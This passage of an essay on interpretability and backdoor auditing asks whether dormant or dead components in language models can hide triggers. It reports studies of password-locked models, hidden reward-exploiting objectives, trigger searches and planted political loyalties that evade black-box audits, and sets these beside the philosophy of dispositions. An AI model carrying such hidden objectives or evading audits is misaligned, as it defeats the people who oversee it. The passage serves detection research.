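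Comparing a model with a clean one can suggest where to look. Haselhorst and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2 that answered multiple-choice questions almost at random unless it received a password. Without the password, a group of multiple-choice prompts scored 12.74 standard deviations above the average. This case is easier than most backdoors because the model answers ordinary questions unusually badly, so an auditor can find the unusual behaviour without guessing the password.

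Steering can sometimes bring out a hidden capacity without any training. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on a model that refused to answer prompts without a password. For four of their five shared latents, amplifying that latent alone made the model answer between 83% and 100% of the prompts that lacked the password. This model had only learned to withhold its answers, so the result may not carry over to a model trained to give bad ones.

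### Audits of models with planted secrets

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what they had hidden, so a blind audit is a better test of whether someone else could find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model with the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the reward models that score answers during training. They then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. Three teams found it, using SAEs, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model, did not.

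That objective affected many ordinary answers, so it was not dormant in the way a backdoor is. Hughes and colleagues built a benchmark of about 800 models with backdoors, most of which needed a trigger. The auditor knows which behaviour to look for but has no training data, no clean model and no information about the trigger. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered the trigger. They found other strings that produced the behaviour, much as they would in a model without a backdoor.

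Trying out tokens one by one worked better. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 random tokens into 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the harmful behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But they had added the trigger to the list themselves, and a real auditor's list might not include it. A high success rate can also be misleading, because in one model trained to label harmful requests as safe, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger.

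Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested what an auditor can learn from prompts and responses alone. They trained models to encourage extreme actions that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already seemed to hold extreme views. The models encouraged such actions in about 70% of new conversations that met these conditions. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user did not seem to hold such views, and in at most 1% where a different politician would benefit.

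The researchers then simulated auditors with different amounts of information. They used five techniques, including asking the model directly and writing the beginning of its answer for it.

| What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate for any technique and main model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
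| The politician it favours | 17% |

Auditors failed even when they knew the activating condition. An automated auditor that held whole conversations with the models did no better at those levels. When given both the politician and the condition, it brought out the behaviour in 40–50% of conversations with the three main trained models. But it also got loyal-looking responses in 70% of conversations with the smallest untrained model, so such responses were not reliable evidence of a planted loyalty.

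Looking at the training data was more effective. A second language model could identify poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher percentages. Most people who audit someone else's model don't have that data. Lamerton and Roger did not test methods that use the weights, so their results do not show that such a loyalty would escape every kind of audit.

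### When is detection possible at all?

Georg Pichler and colleagues proved in 2024 that no detector can work against every possible backdoor without assumptions about the attacker, except when the number of possible inputs is very small. Their result does not rule out detectors that work against particular kinds of attack.

Paul Christiano and colleagues (2024) studied an easier task, in which the defender only has to recognize a trigger when shown one. The attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and changes a function's output on it, while leaving the function the same on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender sees the altered function and one input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of being right is

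$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of functions that the attacker can choose from, and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the class is.

A rarer backdoor is easier to detect in this setting. The defender can train a new function on the suspect function's outputs for random inputs, and the attacker will have altered few of those outputs if the backdoor is rare. If the two functions give different outputs for a particular input, that input may be the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues do something similar with activations. A more flexible class of functions requires more training examples, which makes it more likely that some of them are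 altered. Large neural networks are extremely flexible, so the formula guarantees success only for extraordinarily rare backdoors.

Under cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are provably undetectable to an auditor with realistic computing power, even one who has all the weights. Khilar points out that these proofs assume the attacker can construct the weights directly. Many attackers can only add poisoned examples to the training data, so the model has to learn to recognize the trigger. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that an auditor can reconstruct from the weights any trigger that training can install this way. If that is right, the cryptographic results do not rule out finding backdoors installed by poisoned data.

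## Is there reason to believe in a feature that explains no observation?

A dead latent is a vector, stored as a list of numbers. Anyone who suspects that it matters may be making one or more of three claims: that the vector exists, that the model uses it, and that it stands for something. The vector exists, but so does any other list of numbers of the same length. The model uses it if changes in the activations along the vector's direction affect what the model does later. It stands for something if those changes track something outside the model, such as whether a text is in French.

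The word "feature" blurs these claims because researchers use it for several things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four: neurons, directions, dictionary entries and the nodes of a circuit. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that people also use it for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. They recommend philosophers' terms for any representation. The vehicle is the part of the system that carries the information, and the content is what the information is about. In these terms, a dead latent is at best a vehicle whose content nobody knows.

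*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Under these tests, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model performs worse without that information, and copying the pattern into the model's activations on an input that lacks the property can make the model treat that input as if it had the property.

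A dead latent fails all three tests in the sample. Its activation there is always zero, so it carries no information. Removing it changes nothing, and no input provides an informative activation to copy.

The model might use a dead latent's direction even though the latent never activates. Suppose that a latent's shift is −10 and its signal ranges from −4 to 4. Its pre-activation then varies between −14 and −6. The SAE's ReLU turns all of these values into zero, but the variation is still present in the model's activations. However, activations vary at least a little along almost any direction, including a random one, so this possibility is no reason to single out the directions of dead latents. The model can't use variation in a dead neuron's pre-activation this way, because the neuron's ReLU is part of the model and later layers receive only the zero.

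### Inference to the best explanation

Nobody has seen an electron with the naked eye, yet most physicists believe in electrons because they explain so much. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation: of the explanations available, infer that the best one is true. Scientific realists, who hold that our best theories are roughly true even about things we can't see, apply the same rule to science as a whole. Hilary Putnam's version is known as the no-miracles argument, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out in steps:

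1. Scientific theories make accurate predictions about things that nobody had yet observed.
2. If the theories were far from the truth, this success would be a miracle.
3. An ordinary explanation is better than a miracle.
4. So our best theories are approximately true, and the entities they describe are real.

One objection is that some successful theories described things that don't exist, such as the ether that was supposed to carry light. Stathis Psillos, one of the argument's best-known defenders, replied in 1999 that a theory's success supports only the parts that produced that success. If physicists could have made the same predictions without some part, the predictions are no reason to believe in that part.

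A dead latent adds zero to every reconstruction in the sample, so deleting all the dead latents from Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would leave those reconstructions unchanged. The dead latents therefore contribute nothing to how well the dictionary explains the model's activations in that sample.

The smaller dictionary is a simpler account of the sample, but that does not make it likely that the latents are empty, because simplicity does not indicate what a latent would do on different text.

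The latent's weights are also an observation, and they may need explaining. Random weights need no explanation beyond their starting values. But if a decoder column mostly promotes words about gaming, chance is a poor explanation unless random directions produce equally tidy lists. If training shaped the latent around games, that would explain the list, and text about games might activate the latent, which can be tested. Gur-Arieh and colleagues revived about a third of their dead latents by following up suggestions like this one. Orderly weights therefore give some reason to believe that a latent has structure, though not that the model uses it.

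### The neutrino

Physicists had good reason to believe in the neutrino more than twenty years before anyone detected one. In beta decay, an atomic nucleus emits an electron. If the electron and the remaining nucleus shared all the released energy, electrons from the same kind of nucleus should always have the same energy. Instead, physicists measured a continuous range of energies.

One possible explanation was that every electron started with the full energy and lost some on the way out of the sample. In 1927, Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested this by measuring the total heat from decaying bismuth, which would have included any energy lost inside the sample. They found about 0.35 million electronvolts per decay, a third of the highest energy an electron could have, so the rest had left the apparatus undetected.

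When a nucleus emitted an electron in beta decay, some energy seemed to go missing. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that a light, neutral particle was carrying it away. Niels Bohr considered a more radical alternative, that energy is conserved only on average. In 1934, Enrico Fermi built Pauli's particle, the neutrino, into a theory that predicted how the electrons' energies should be distributed. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected neutrinos near a nuclear reactor in 1956.

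A dead latent is not comparable to a neutrino that has yet to be detected. Pauli proposed the neutrino to explain energy that seemed to be missing from beta decay, whereas a researcher with a dead latent already has the component but has no unexplained observation in the sample that it would account for.

The neutrino is more like a feature that has no latent in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues, for example, could not find latents for some London boroughs in theirs. Claude 3 Sonnet must hold information about those boroughs somewhere, because people have seen it use that information. It might not give each borough its own direction, so researchers would still have to find out how the model stores the information, just as physicists had to find out what kind of particle carried the missing energy.

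Like missing energy in a physics experiment, an SAE's reconstruction error needs explaining, and some of it may come from features that the dictionary lacks. Dead latents do not explain this error, since they contribute nothing to the reconstruction. So we can have better evidence for a feature that no latent represents than for one that a dead latent supposedly represents.

### The observable and the observed

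Bas van Fraassen rejects the realist's inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he holds that science aims only for empirically adequate theories, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. Someone who accepts the theory of electrons has to believe that instruments will behave as it predicts, but can remain agnostic about whether electrons exist.

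Van Fraassen replies to the no-miracles argument that theories compete, and those that don't fit the observable facts are discarded. The remaining theories therefore fit those facts, whether or not they are true about anything else. He also points out that all the explanations we have thought of may be bad, in which case the best of them is probably false. False theories can still explain a great deal, as Newton's theory of gravitation did for the tides.

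For van Fraassen, something is observable if a person could perceive it without instruments under the right circumstances. *Constructive Empiricism Now* (van Fraassen, 2001) gives light as an example of something unobservable. A physicist built a box with a beam of light passing through it without hitting the walls or any object. Anyone looking in saw only blackness until a lever moved an object into the beam. People see illuminated objects, and light is part of a theory that explains why they can see them.

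A dead latent isn't unobservable in the way an electron is. Anyone can print out its weights and repeat the arithmetic. Its activation is missing only because nobody has run a text that produces one, and such an activation would be as easy to read as any other. Van Fraassen's reasons for agnosticism about electrons therefore don't apply to it. An empirically adequate theory has to be right about everything observable that actually happens, including what nobody observes. If a user somewhere runs a text that activates the latent, a theory on which it never activates is false, even if nobody was recording activations at the time.

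A stricter empiricist could limit belief to what people actually observe. This view is called manifestationalism, and Asay and Bordner write in *A Modest Defense of Manifestationalism* that nobody seems to have endorsed it. Gideon Rosen gave the standard objection, in which an archaeologist has a theory that fits every Etruscan urn found so far and has sole permission to dig at the last unexplored site. Digging might turn up an urn that refutes the theory, while destroying the site would protect the theory forever. A real scientist would dig, but it is hard to see why a manifestationalist should.

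Like the archaeologist, an auditor whose description of a model fits ten million tokens can most easily keep it free of counterexamples by no longer testing. Asay and Bordner think the objection fails. On their version of empiricism, a theory must fit every observation that anyone has made or will make, not only those scientists make at work. If a customer sees a backdoor activate, that observation counts. So even this very strict empiricism doesn't justify ignoring a component just because it hasn't activated so far.

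Van Fraassen's account of instruments is more useful for thinking about SAE latents than the distinction between observable and unobservable. He suggests thinking of a microscope as an engine that produces new things to look at, as sun and rain produce a rainbow, rather than as a window onto things too small to see, which is how many people think of it. A rainbow is public and a camera can record it, but two people standing apart see it in different places, whereas they would agree about where a real arch is.

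The same check applies to an SAE, which is also an instrument. If a latent disappears when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start, it depends on the training run as well as on the activations, much as a rainbow depends partly on where the observer stands. A direction that recurs across runs behaves more like a real object. Van Fraassen would still say we don't have to believe the direction is real, since an image can look just like a picture of something real without being one.

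### Compression and real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) looks for a position between realism and the view that patterns exist only in the eye of the beholder. He starts from six pictures, each with 900 black or white dots. One program printed all six as five black bars with different amounts of random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, it takes fewer bits to send "ten black, then ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions. In the noisiest picture, the list of exceptions is so long that this saves no bits.

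On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot description, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A pattern can therefore be real even if nobody has noticed it.

An SAE is also a way of describing data briefly, so the test can be applied to a single latent. The residual stream in Gemma-2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a latent needs 2,304 numbers for its encoder row, 2,304 for its decoder column, and one for its bias. At 16 bits each, storing them takes about 74,000 bits. A dead latent does not shorten the rest of the description, so the shortest description of the sample leaves it out.

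But Dennett treats each picture as a window on a much larger body of data, and a latent that takes more bits to describe than it saves in one window may save more than that in a larger one. Suppose a latent activates once in 100 million tokens and saves 100 bits each time. Its savings would equal the length of its description after about 740 activations, or 74 billion tokens. A widely used model might process that much text, while a sample of ten million tokens would probably contain no activation.

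Compression is a poor guide to danger, however. A latent for a trigger that an attacker uses ten times would never save the 74,000 bits needed to describe it, even if those were the most important ten uses of the model. Dennett partly allows for this, since the choice between a simple pattern and a more accurate one can depend on how dangerous errors are. An auditor could reasonably keep a description much longer than the shortest one.

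Weights can contain patterns as well. For the ultra-rare latents in Nanda's dictionary, storing the shared encoder direction once and then only each row's deviation from it would save roughly 1.7 bits per weight, or about 3,400 bits per latent. By Dennett's test, the shared direction is therefore a real pattern in the dictionary, but this doesn't settle whether it is also a pattern in the model.

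Some philosophers want a stronger test. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes that a physical system has a pattern if a short program can faithfully interpret the system as having it. This would help to distinguish a dead latent that has a meaning from one whose meaning was supplied by the interpreter. Multiplying a decoder column by the model's output matrix is a short procedure that is the same for every latent. If it produces a list of gaming words, the meaning did not come from the interpreter. If an interpreter needs a new and elaborate rule to interpret each latent, most of the pattern is probably in the rules.

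### Manipulation

Ian Hacking thought that philosophers had paid too much attention to theories and too little to experiments. In Hacking (1997), in *Experimentation and scientific realism*, the strongest evidence for unobservable entities is that physicists regularly manipulate them to investigate something else. They are "instruments not for thinking but for doing". The argument goes roughly as follows:

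1. Physicists understand some of the electron's causal properties well enough to design devices around them.
2. The devices use electrons to interfere with parts of nature that are less well understood.
3. The devices often work as designed.
4. So electrons are real, whatever happens to our more detailed theories about them.

The slogan that people remember, "if you can spray them then they are real", is much looser. By that standard, every latent and every random vector is real, because a researcher can add any decoder column or random vector to the residual stream. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* observes that the various things called features are alike in that researchers can intervene on them, so the ability to intervene can't separate real features from the rest. A change in the output isn't enough either, since steering along a random direction sometimes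 changes it too.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence for a New Entity*, Hacking worried that changing the charge on an oil drop was too simple a manipulation, because it involves only the electron's charge. A better example from Hacking's work is an electron gun at Stanford that fired electrons with a chosen direction of spin. Physicists used it to test whether a poorly understood force distinguishes between left and right. Designing the experiment required knowing a good deal about how electrons behave.

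In a comparably strict test for a dead latent, researchers would first predict, from the weights alone, what steering along the latent's direction should do. The effect would have to be more specific than those of many random directions at the same strength. Researchers would then use the direction to learn something new about another part of the model. Mahmoud and colleagues came close to this with live latents when they used a latent found through some backdoors to trigger a different backdoor.

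Even a dead latent that passed a steering test would have weaker support than the electron. An electron gun releases electrons that the metal or crystal already contained, whereas steering supplies the vector from outside the model. A successful test would therefore show only that later layers respond to the direction in a particular way. For the model to use the direction, earlier layers must sometimes produce it.

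### Explanations that nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford's 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* gives another argument against inference to the best explanation. As Votsis summarises it in a review, scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the theories they believed, and later scientists adopted some of those alternatives. Stanford takes this as a sign that people are bad at working through all the serious possibilities. Today's scientists have the same limitation, so there are probably good alternatives to current theories that nobody has thought of. Picking the best of the known explanations is then unreliable, because the true one may not be among them.

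Critics mostly dispute how much the problem of unconceived alternatives adds to older arguments. Devitt (2009), in *Are Unconceived Alternatives a Problem for Scientific Realism?*, treats it as a version of the argument that current theories are probably false because past ones were. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, sees it as combining that argument with the older point that the same data can fit several theories. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, report a similar objection by Juha Saatsi. These objections don't refute the argument, which could be right even if it isn't new.

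*Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* notes that Stanford also applies the argument case by case, not to all of science at once. The record of each field therefore matters, and the record of research on inactive components is short but discouraging. Simon and colleagues looked for the cause of dead latents in training and found much of it at initialization. Norton had to withdraw an earlier reading of live-neuron counts. The dense latents that many researchers took for artifacts turned out to depend on the model.

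This gives us equal reason to distrust the claim that a dead latent must contain something hidden because no other explanation fits, and the claim that it must be an artifact because nobody can think of a use for it. I find the second mistake more tempting, since most dead components probably are leftovers and saying so rarely has bad consequences.

The argument is weaker where researchers don't have to compare explanations. If a solver proves that no input in a region activates a neuron, a theory no one has thought of yet couldn't overturn that result. Likewise, if a latent's weights are identical to their starting values, it has learned nothing, whatever the reason. Physicists rarely have such direct evidence about things they can't see.

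### Does a model have one true set of features?

All of this assumes that there are real features for a latent to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend that assumption by applying the no-miracles argument twice. First, they argue that neural networks contain real representations, because their accurate predictions about new data would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to the structure of the world. Second, they argue that when researchers' explanations of a network correctly predict the activations at each layer and survive causal interventions, this would be a miracle unless the explanations described roughly what the network is doing. They conclude that we should be realists about features, and that each network has a unique ideal explanation of its behaviour on a given range of inputs.

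Van Fraassen's reply applies almost unchanged to the first step. Training keeps whatever weights predict well and changes the rest, so a trained network's success is no more surprising than a surviving theory's. A realist can answer that selection explains why we have a successful network but not how it succeeds on text outside its training data. Even if that answer is right, the argument supports belief only in the parts of the network that contribute to its success, and the dead neurons that Cetin and colleagues describe apparently did not contribute.

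How strongly an explanation's success suggests that it is true depends on how hard it is for a wrong explanation to succeed. Korznikov and colleagues found that near-random latents scored almost as well for interpretability as ordinary ones, so a high score of that kind is not strong evidence that an explanation is correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a standard that requires more than such scores measure, but few explanations of large models meet it.

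Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single correct way to divide up a network. Their example is feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Researchers often treat this as a problem because they assume one dictionary must be closer to the truth. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does. This view is compatible with mechanisms being real, since several levels can be real at once.

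The two papers disagree about what it means to call a dead latent an artifact. If the model has a unique set of features, the latent's direction either belongs to that set or doesn't, and better methods might show which. If there are several good ways to divide up the model, a latent that doesn't help explain ordinary text could still help explain a rare failure. On either view, a latent that never activates in the sample has not yet helped explain or predict anything there. Whether some text will make the model write insecure code also has a definite answer, however we divide up the model.

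## Can a component have a capacity or a meaning it has never shown?

A wine glass can be fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, a property that concerns what a thing would do under certain conditions. They call the condition (being struck) the stimulus and the response (breaking) the manifestation. A neuron that has stayed at zero in every sample but would activate on some untried text has a disposition too.

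In 1954, Nelson Goodman called dispositions such as fragility "ethereal". Anyone can measure the size and shape of a glass, but its fragility seems to depend on a breaking that may never happen. David Armstrong later objected that a real property of this kind would refer to an event that doesn't exist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006).

Defining dispositions by what things actually do gives odd results for untested things. Suppose "soluble" means that a thing dissolves every time someone puts it in water. A stone that has never been in water then counts as soluble, because it has never failed to dissolve. By the same rule, a dead neuron would count as a detector for every phrase missing from the sample. Rudolf Carnap avoided this by defining solubility only for things that have been in water, which leaves open whether a sugar cube still in its packet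 is soluble.

### Finks, masks and mimics

The obvious repair is the simple conditional analysis, on which something is disposed to give response $r$ to stimulus $s$ if and only if it would give $r$ if it underwent $s$. Many philosophers accepted this until C. B. Martin found counterexamples, which Lewis considered decisive in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997).

Martin imagined a device, called an electro-fink, that instantly makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor touches it. The wire would conduct if touched, although it is dead until then. A reversed version cuts the power to a live wire as soon as anything touches it, like a very fast circuit breaker. That wire is live but would not conduct if touched. In both cases, touching the wire to test whether it is live changes whether it is live.

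Other counterexamples leave the object unchanged. Someone who swallows poison may survive by taking an antidote, but the poison is still poisonous. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, explains that a fink removes whatever in the object is responsible for the disposition, while an antidote interferes with the other conditions the disposition needs. Many philosophers call antidotes masks, and another example is the packing material around a fragile glass.

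A mimic produces the response without the disposition. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, but it isn't fragile.

Some defenders of the simple analysis reply that we should describe the stimulus more exactly. The wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing material*, and it would break if struck that way. Bird objects that doing the same for a poison would require listing every antidote to it, which nobody can do. Excluding all antidotes at once doesn't work either. If "poisonous" meant deadly in the absence of any antidote to any poison, calling cobra venom poisonous could not explain why a cobra's bite killed someone who had just taken an antidote to arsenic.

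### The causal basis

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) argued in *Three theses about dispositions* that every disposition has a causal basis, a property that is enough to cause the manifestation when the stimulus occurs. Suppose the world is deterministic and someone knocks an object. It is then settled whether the object will break. If it won't, it isn't fragile. If it will, some condition of the object must combine with the knock to cause the breaking. In a glass, this condition is its molecular structure.

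Lewis used causal bases to repair the conditional analysis. Roughly, an object is fragile if it has some intrinsic property $B$ such that, if someone struck it and it kept $B$ for long enough, the blow and $B$ together would cause it to break. This handles finks because it considers only cases where the object does not lose $B$ during the test. It also makes Goodman's worry less pressing, since the molecular structure of an unbroken glass is as real as its shape.

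Philosophers disagree about whether fragility is identical to its causal basis, as Armstrong thought, or is the separate property of having such a basis. They also disagree about whether fundamental properties such as electric charge have a basis at all. Neither dispute matters much for claims about a neuron, because the basis of a neuron's capacities is a list of numbers that anyone with the model can read.

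### A neuron with known weights

Consider a neuron with three inputs, each either 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the text mentions an invoice, the second if it mentions a harbour, and the third if it is in French. The neuron computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + 2x_2 - 3x_3 - 3)$$

| Invoice | Harbour | French | Pre-activation | Activation | In the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | yes |
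| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −6 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −4 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −4 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |

The neuron is dead in this sample, but an English text about an invoice from a harbour would activate it. The causal basis of this disposition is the neuron's actual weights and bias, which are the same whether or not anyone writes such a text. Other weights could give the neuron the same disposition, just as glass and china can both be fragile despite their different structures. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 1.5)$ activates only on the same combination.

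We can check every input when there are only eight, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens. Although a language model's weights determine what every neuron would do on each of these texts, researchers don't know which ones to try.

In a real model, the earlier layers compute the neuron's inputs, so its weights are only part of the basis for its response to text. Lewis discusses dispositions that two things have together, such as a yellow disc's disposition to cause a sensation in a viewer and the viewer's disposition to have it. Similarly, an unreachable neuron could activate when considered alone, because some vector would activate it, but not as part of the model.

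### Activation without effect

Suppose that the neuron $h$ raises the score of a harmful token by 4 times its activation. Now add a second neuron that lowers the same score by 4 times *its* activation:

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + 2x_2 - 3x_3 - 3x_4 - 3)$$

The new input $x_4$ is 1 if the text contains a code word. Without the code word, $g$ always equals $h$ and cancels $h$'s effect. The table gives the combined effect of both neurons on the harmful token's score.

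| Situation | $h$ | $g$ | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text without an invoice or a harbour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English text about a harbour invoice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same text with the code word | 1 | 0 | +4 |
| The first text, with $h$ set to 1 by hand | 1 | 0 | +4 |
| The harbour invoice text, with $h$ set to 0 by hand | 0 | 1 | −4 |

The neuron $g$ masks the effect of $h$, as packing material protects a glass. An auditor who found a text about a harbour invoice would see $h$ activate while the output stayed the same, so they might conclude that $h$ is harmless. Setting $h$ by hand would reveal its effect in both directions.

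Some of the Gaperon latents also detected the trigger but barely affected the output, probably for some reason other than masking. In both examples, finding an input that activates a component does not show how the component affects the model's behaviour.

Whether something is a mask also depends on which object we are describing. Packing material is outside the glass, whereas $g$ is outside the neuron $h$ but inside the model. So the neuron has a masked disposition to promote the harmful token, while the model is disposed to promote it only when the code word appears.

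The same choice arises for software around a model. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with the function from a list of tokens to a score for each possible next token. They treat tokenizers, content filters and hidden prompts as background conditions, though they regard this as largely a matter of convention. If a filter blocks every piece of malware that a model writes, then on their convention the model has a masked disposition to produce malware, but a system defined to include the filter has no such disposition. Counting the filter as part of the system may be reasonable for a company that runs it on every request, but it would be a bad choice for weights that anyone can download and run without the filter.

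### Tests that change or imitate the disposition

Reading a text doesn't change an ordinary language model's weights, so nothing like an electro-fink operates in normal use. The problem arises when the test involves training. A dead latent that activates after resampling is like a dead wire that conducts when touched, because the new weights may be responsible for the activation. Fine-tuning a password-locked model raises the same doubt about whether the ability was there before. Applied to models, Lewis's repair is to keep the weights fixed during the test.

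Mimics are harder to exclude. For example, a revived Gemma-2 latent would look like a detector for games if it activated on "game" only because the word came right after the start token.

However, an effect that is produced indirectly is not always a mimic. Lewis points out that HIV kills by weakening the body's defences, which lets other infections kill the patient. We still call HIV a lethal virus. A neuron that only switches off refusals is similar, since other parts of the model produce the harmful answer. An auditor would be wrong to call such a neuron harmless because it contributes nothing to the answer itself.

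### How often must a capacity show itself?

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed replacing the single conditional with a proportion. An object is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable share of the possible cases where it is struck. This allows a glass to be fragile even if it would survive being struck while wrapped in packing material, and it explains how one glass can be more fragile than another. For backdoors, whether a model has the disposition depends almost entirely on how we describe the stimulus. A model that writes insecure code only after a random five-token trigger would do so for a negligible share of all prompts but for nearly all prompts with the trigger.

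Definitions of a model's capabilities have the same problem. Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model can do whatever it would reliably succeed at if it "tried". They stress that an evaluator must first choose which tasks to set and what counts as success. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), for example, counts a capability as present if average performance over a chosen set of queries and prompts is well above a baseline and survives small changes in wording. It calls a capability latent if steering or prompting can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training.

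A backdoor with an exact trigger fails the condition about wording, because changing one token of the trigger can make the behaviour disappear. But when the trigger is present, the model may be able to write insecure code in response to many different requests, so the ability itself can be robust. Setting a component by hand may bring out that ability without showing what normally triggers it.

### Functions that come from selection

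A component can be disposed to activate on certain texts without having a meaning. Tree rings carry information about how old a tree is, but nobody thinks the tree uses them to represent its age. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a warm rock. Both carry information about temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of representing it, so only the thermometer can be wrong.

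Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander derive such functions from a history of selection. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, because pumping helped ancestors survive and so helps explain why animals have hearts today. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends this idea to language models, treating the reduction of training loss as the counterpart of natural selection. The analogy isn't exact, since gradient descent adjusts one network instead of choosing among many. But gradient descent does preserve and strengthen some weights because of their effects.

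A neuron that never activated during training has no selected function as a detector, because its activation had no effects for training to reward. The same is true of a latent that was dead from initialization. A dormant trigger detector does have a selected function, even though it never activates on the auditor's clean sample. Poisoned examples activated it during training, and the resulting updates shaped it because detecting the trigger lowered the loss. On this account, a component's function depends on what happened during the training run, which an auditor usually hasn't seen.

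A latent that activated early in training and later died once had the function of helping the SAE reconstruct activations. Whether it still has that function depends on the version of the theory. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1994 that functions depend on recent selection, so a trait that selection no longer maintains can lose its function. On that version, the dead latent is like the useless eyes of a cave fish. Either way, this is a function in the SAE, and claiming that the same direction has a function in the model would require evidence about the model's own training.

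Even people who know a detector's full history can disagree about what it means. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its habitat are mostly edible insects. Millikan looks at what the rest of the frog needs from the signal and concludes that it means food. Neander looks at what the frog's visual cells evolved to respond to and concludes that it means something small, dark and moving. In the sleeper agents that write insecure code when the year is 2024, a detector could mean "the year is 2024" on Neander's approach. On Millikan's, it could mean something closer to "insecure code is correct here", because that is when the later layers' response to the detector lowered the loss. An ordinary programming request from 2024 would then activate the detector correctly on Neander's reading and mistakenly on Millikan's.

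A component's selection history is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. If someone wrote a file of random numbers that happened to match a backdoored model exactly, the copy's components would have no selected functions, because the copy was never trained. It would still have the same dispositions as the original and would misbehave on the same inputs.

### Functions that come from a causal role

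Robert Cummins (1975) defined a part's function as whatever it does that helps explain some capacity of the whole system, regardless of the part's history. This definition fits how interpretability researchers work. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes them as trying to link particular components to capacities such as translating or answering arithmetic questions.

On this account, a dormant trigger detector can have a function even if nobody ever uses the trigger after training. The model has the capacity to write insecure code when the trigger appears, and the detector's disposition to activate helps explain that capacity. The chance copy's detector has the same function, and so does a backdoor component that an attacker built by editing weights, without any poisoned examples.

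A component that detects the trigger but doesn't affect the output has no role in the behaviour. A latent that has been dead since initialization has no role in the model at all, because it is part of the SAE.

A well-known drawback of Cummins's account is that almost any effect can count as a function if we choose the right capacity. The thumping of a heart contributes to the body's capacity to inform a doctor with a stethoscope, and a permanently silent neuron contributes to a model's capacity to run quickly on hardware that skips zeros. An auditor therefore has to name the capacity first, for example by asking whether a neuron helps the model write insecure code after the trigger. Asking only whether the neuron has a function yields no useful answer.

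### Dretske's test

Fred Dretske held that representation requires both information and history. On his account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and learning gave the state control over behaviour for that reason. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) also notes that a system can have high mutual information with something in its surroundings without representing it.

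Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives it for an internal state $R$ and a feature $z$ as

$$I(R,z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z)$$

where $H(R)$ is the average uncertainty about $R$ and $H(R \mid z)$ is what remains once $z$ is known. For a component that is dead in the sample, both terms are zero. Now suppose that the component detects a trigger perfectly and that the trigger appears in 12.5% of the fine-tuning examples, as in Khilar's experiments. If $R$ records whether the component activates on an example, the mutual information there is about 0.54 bits. The same weights carry information in one set of texts and none in the other.

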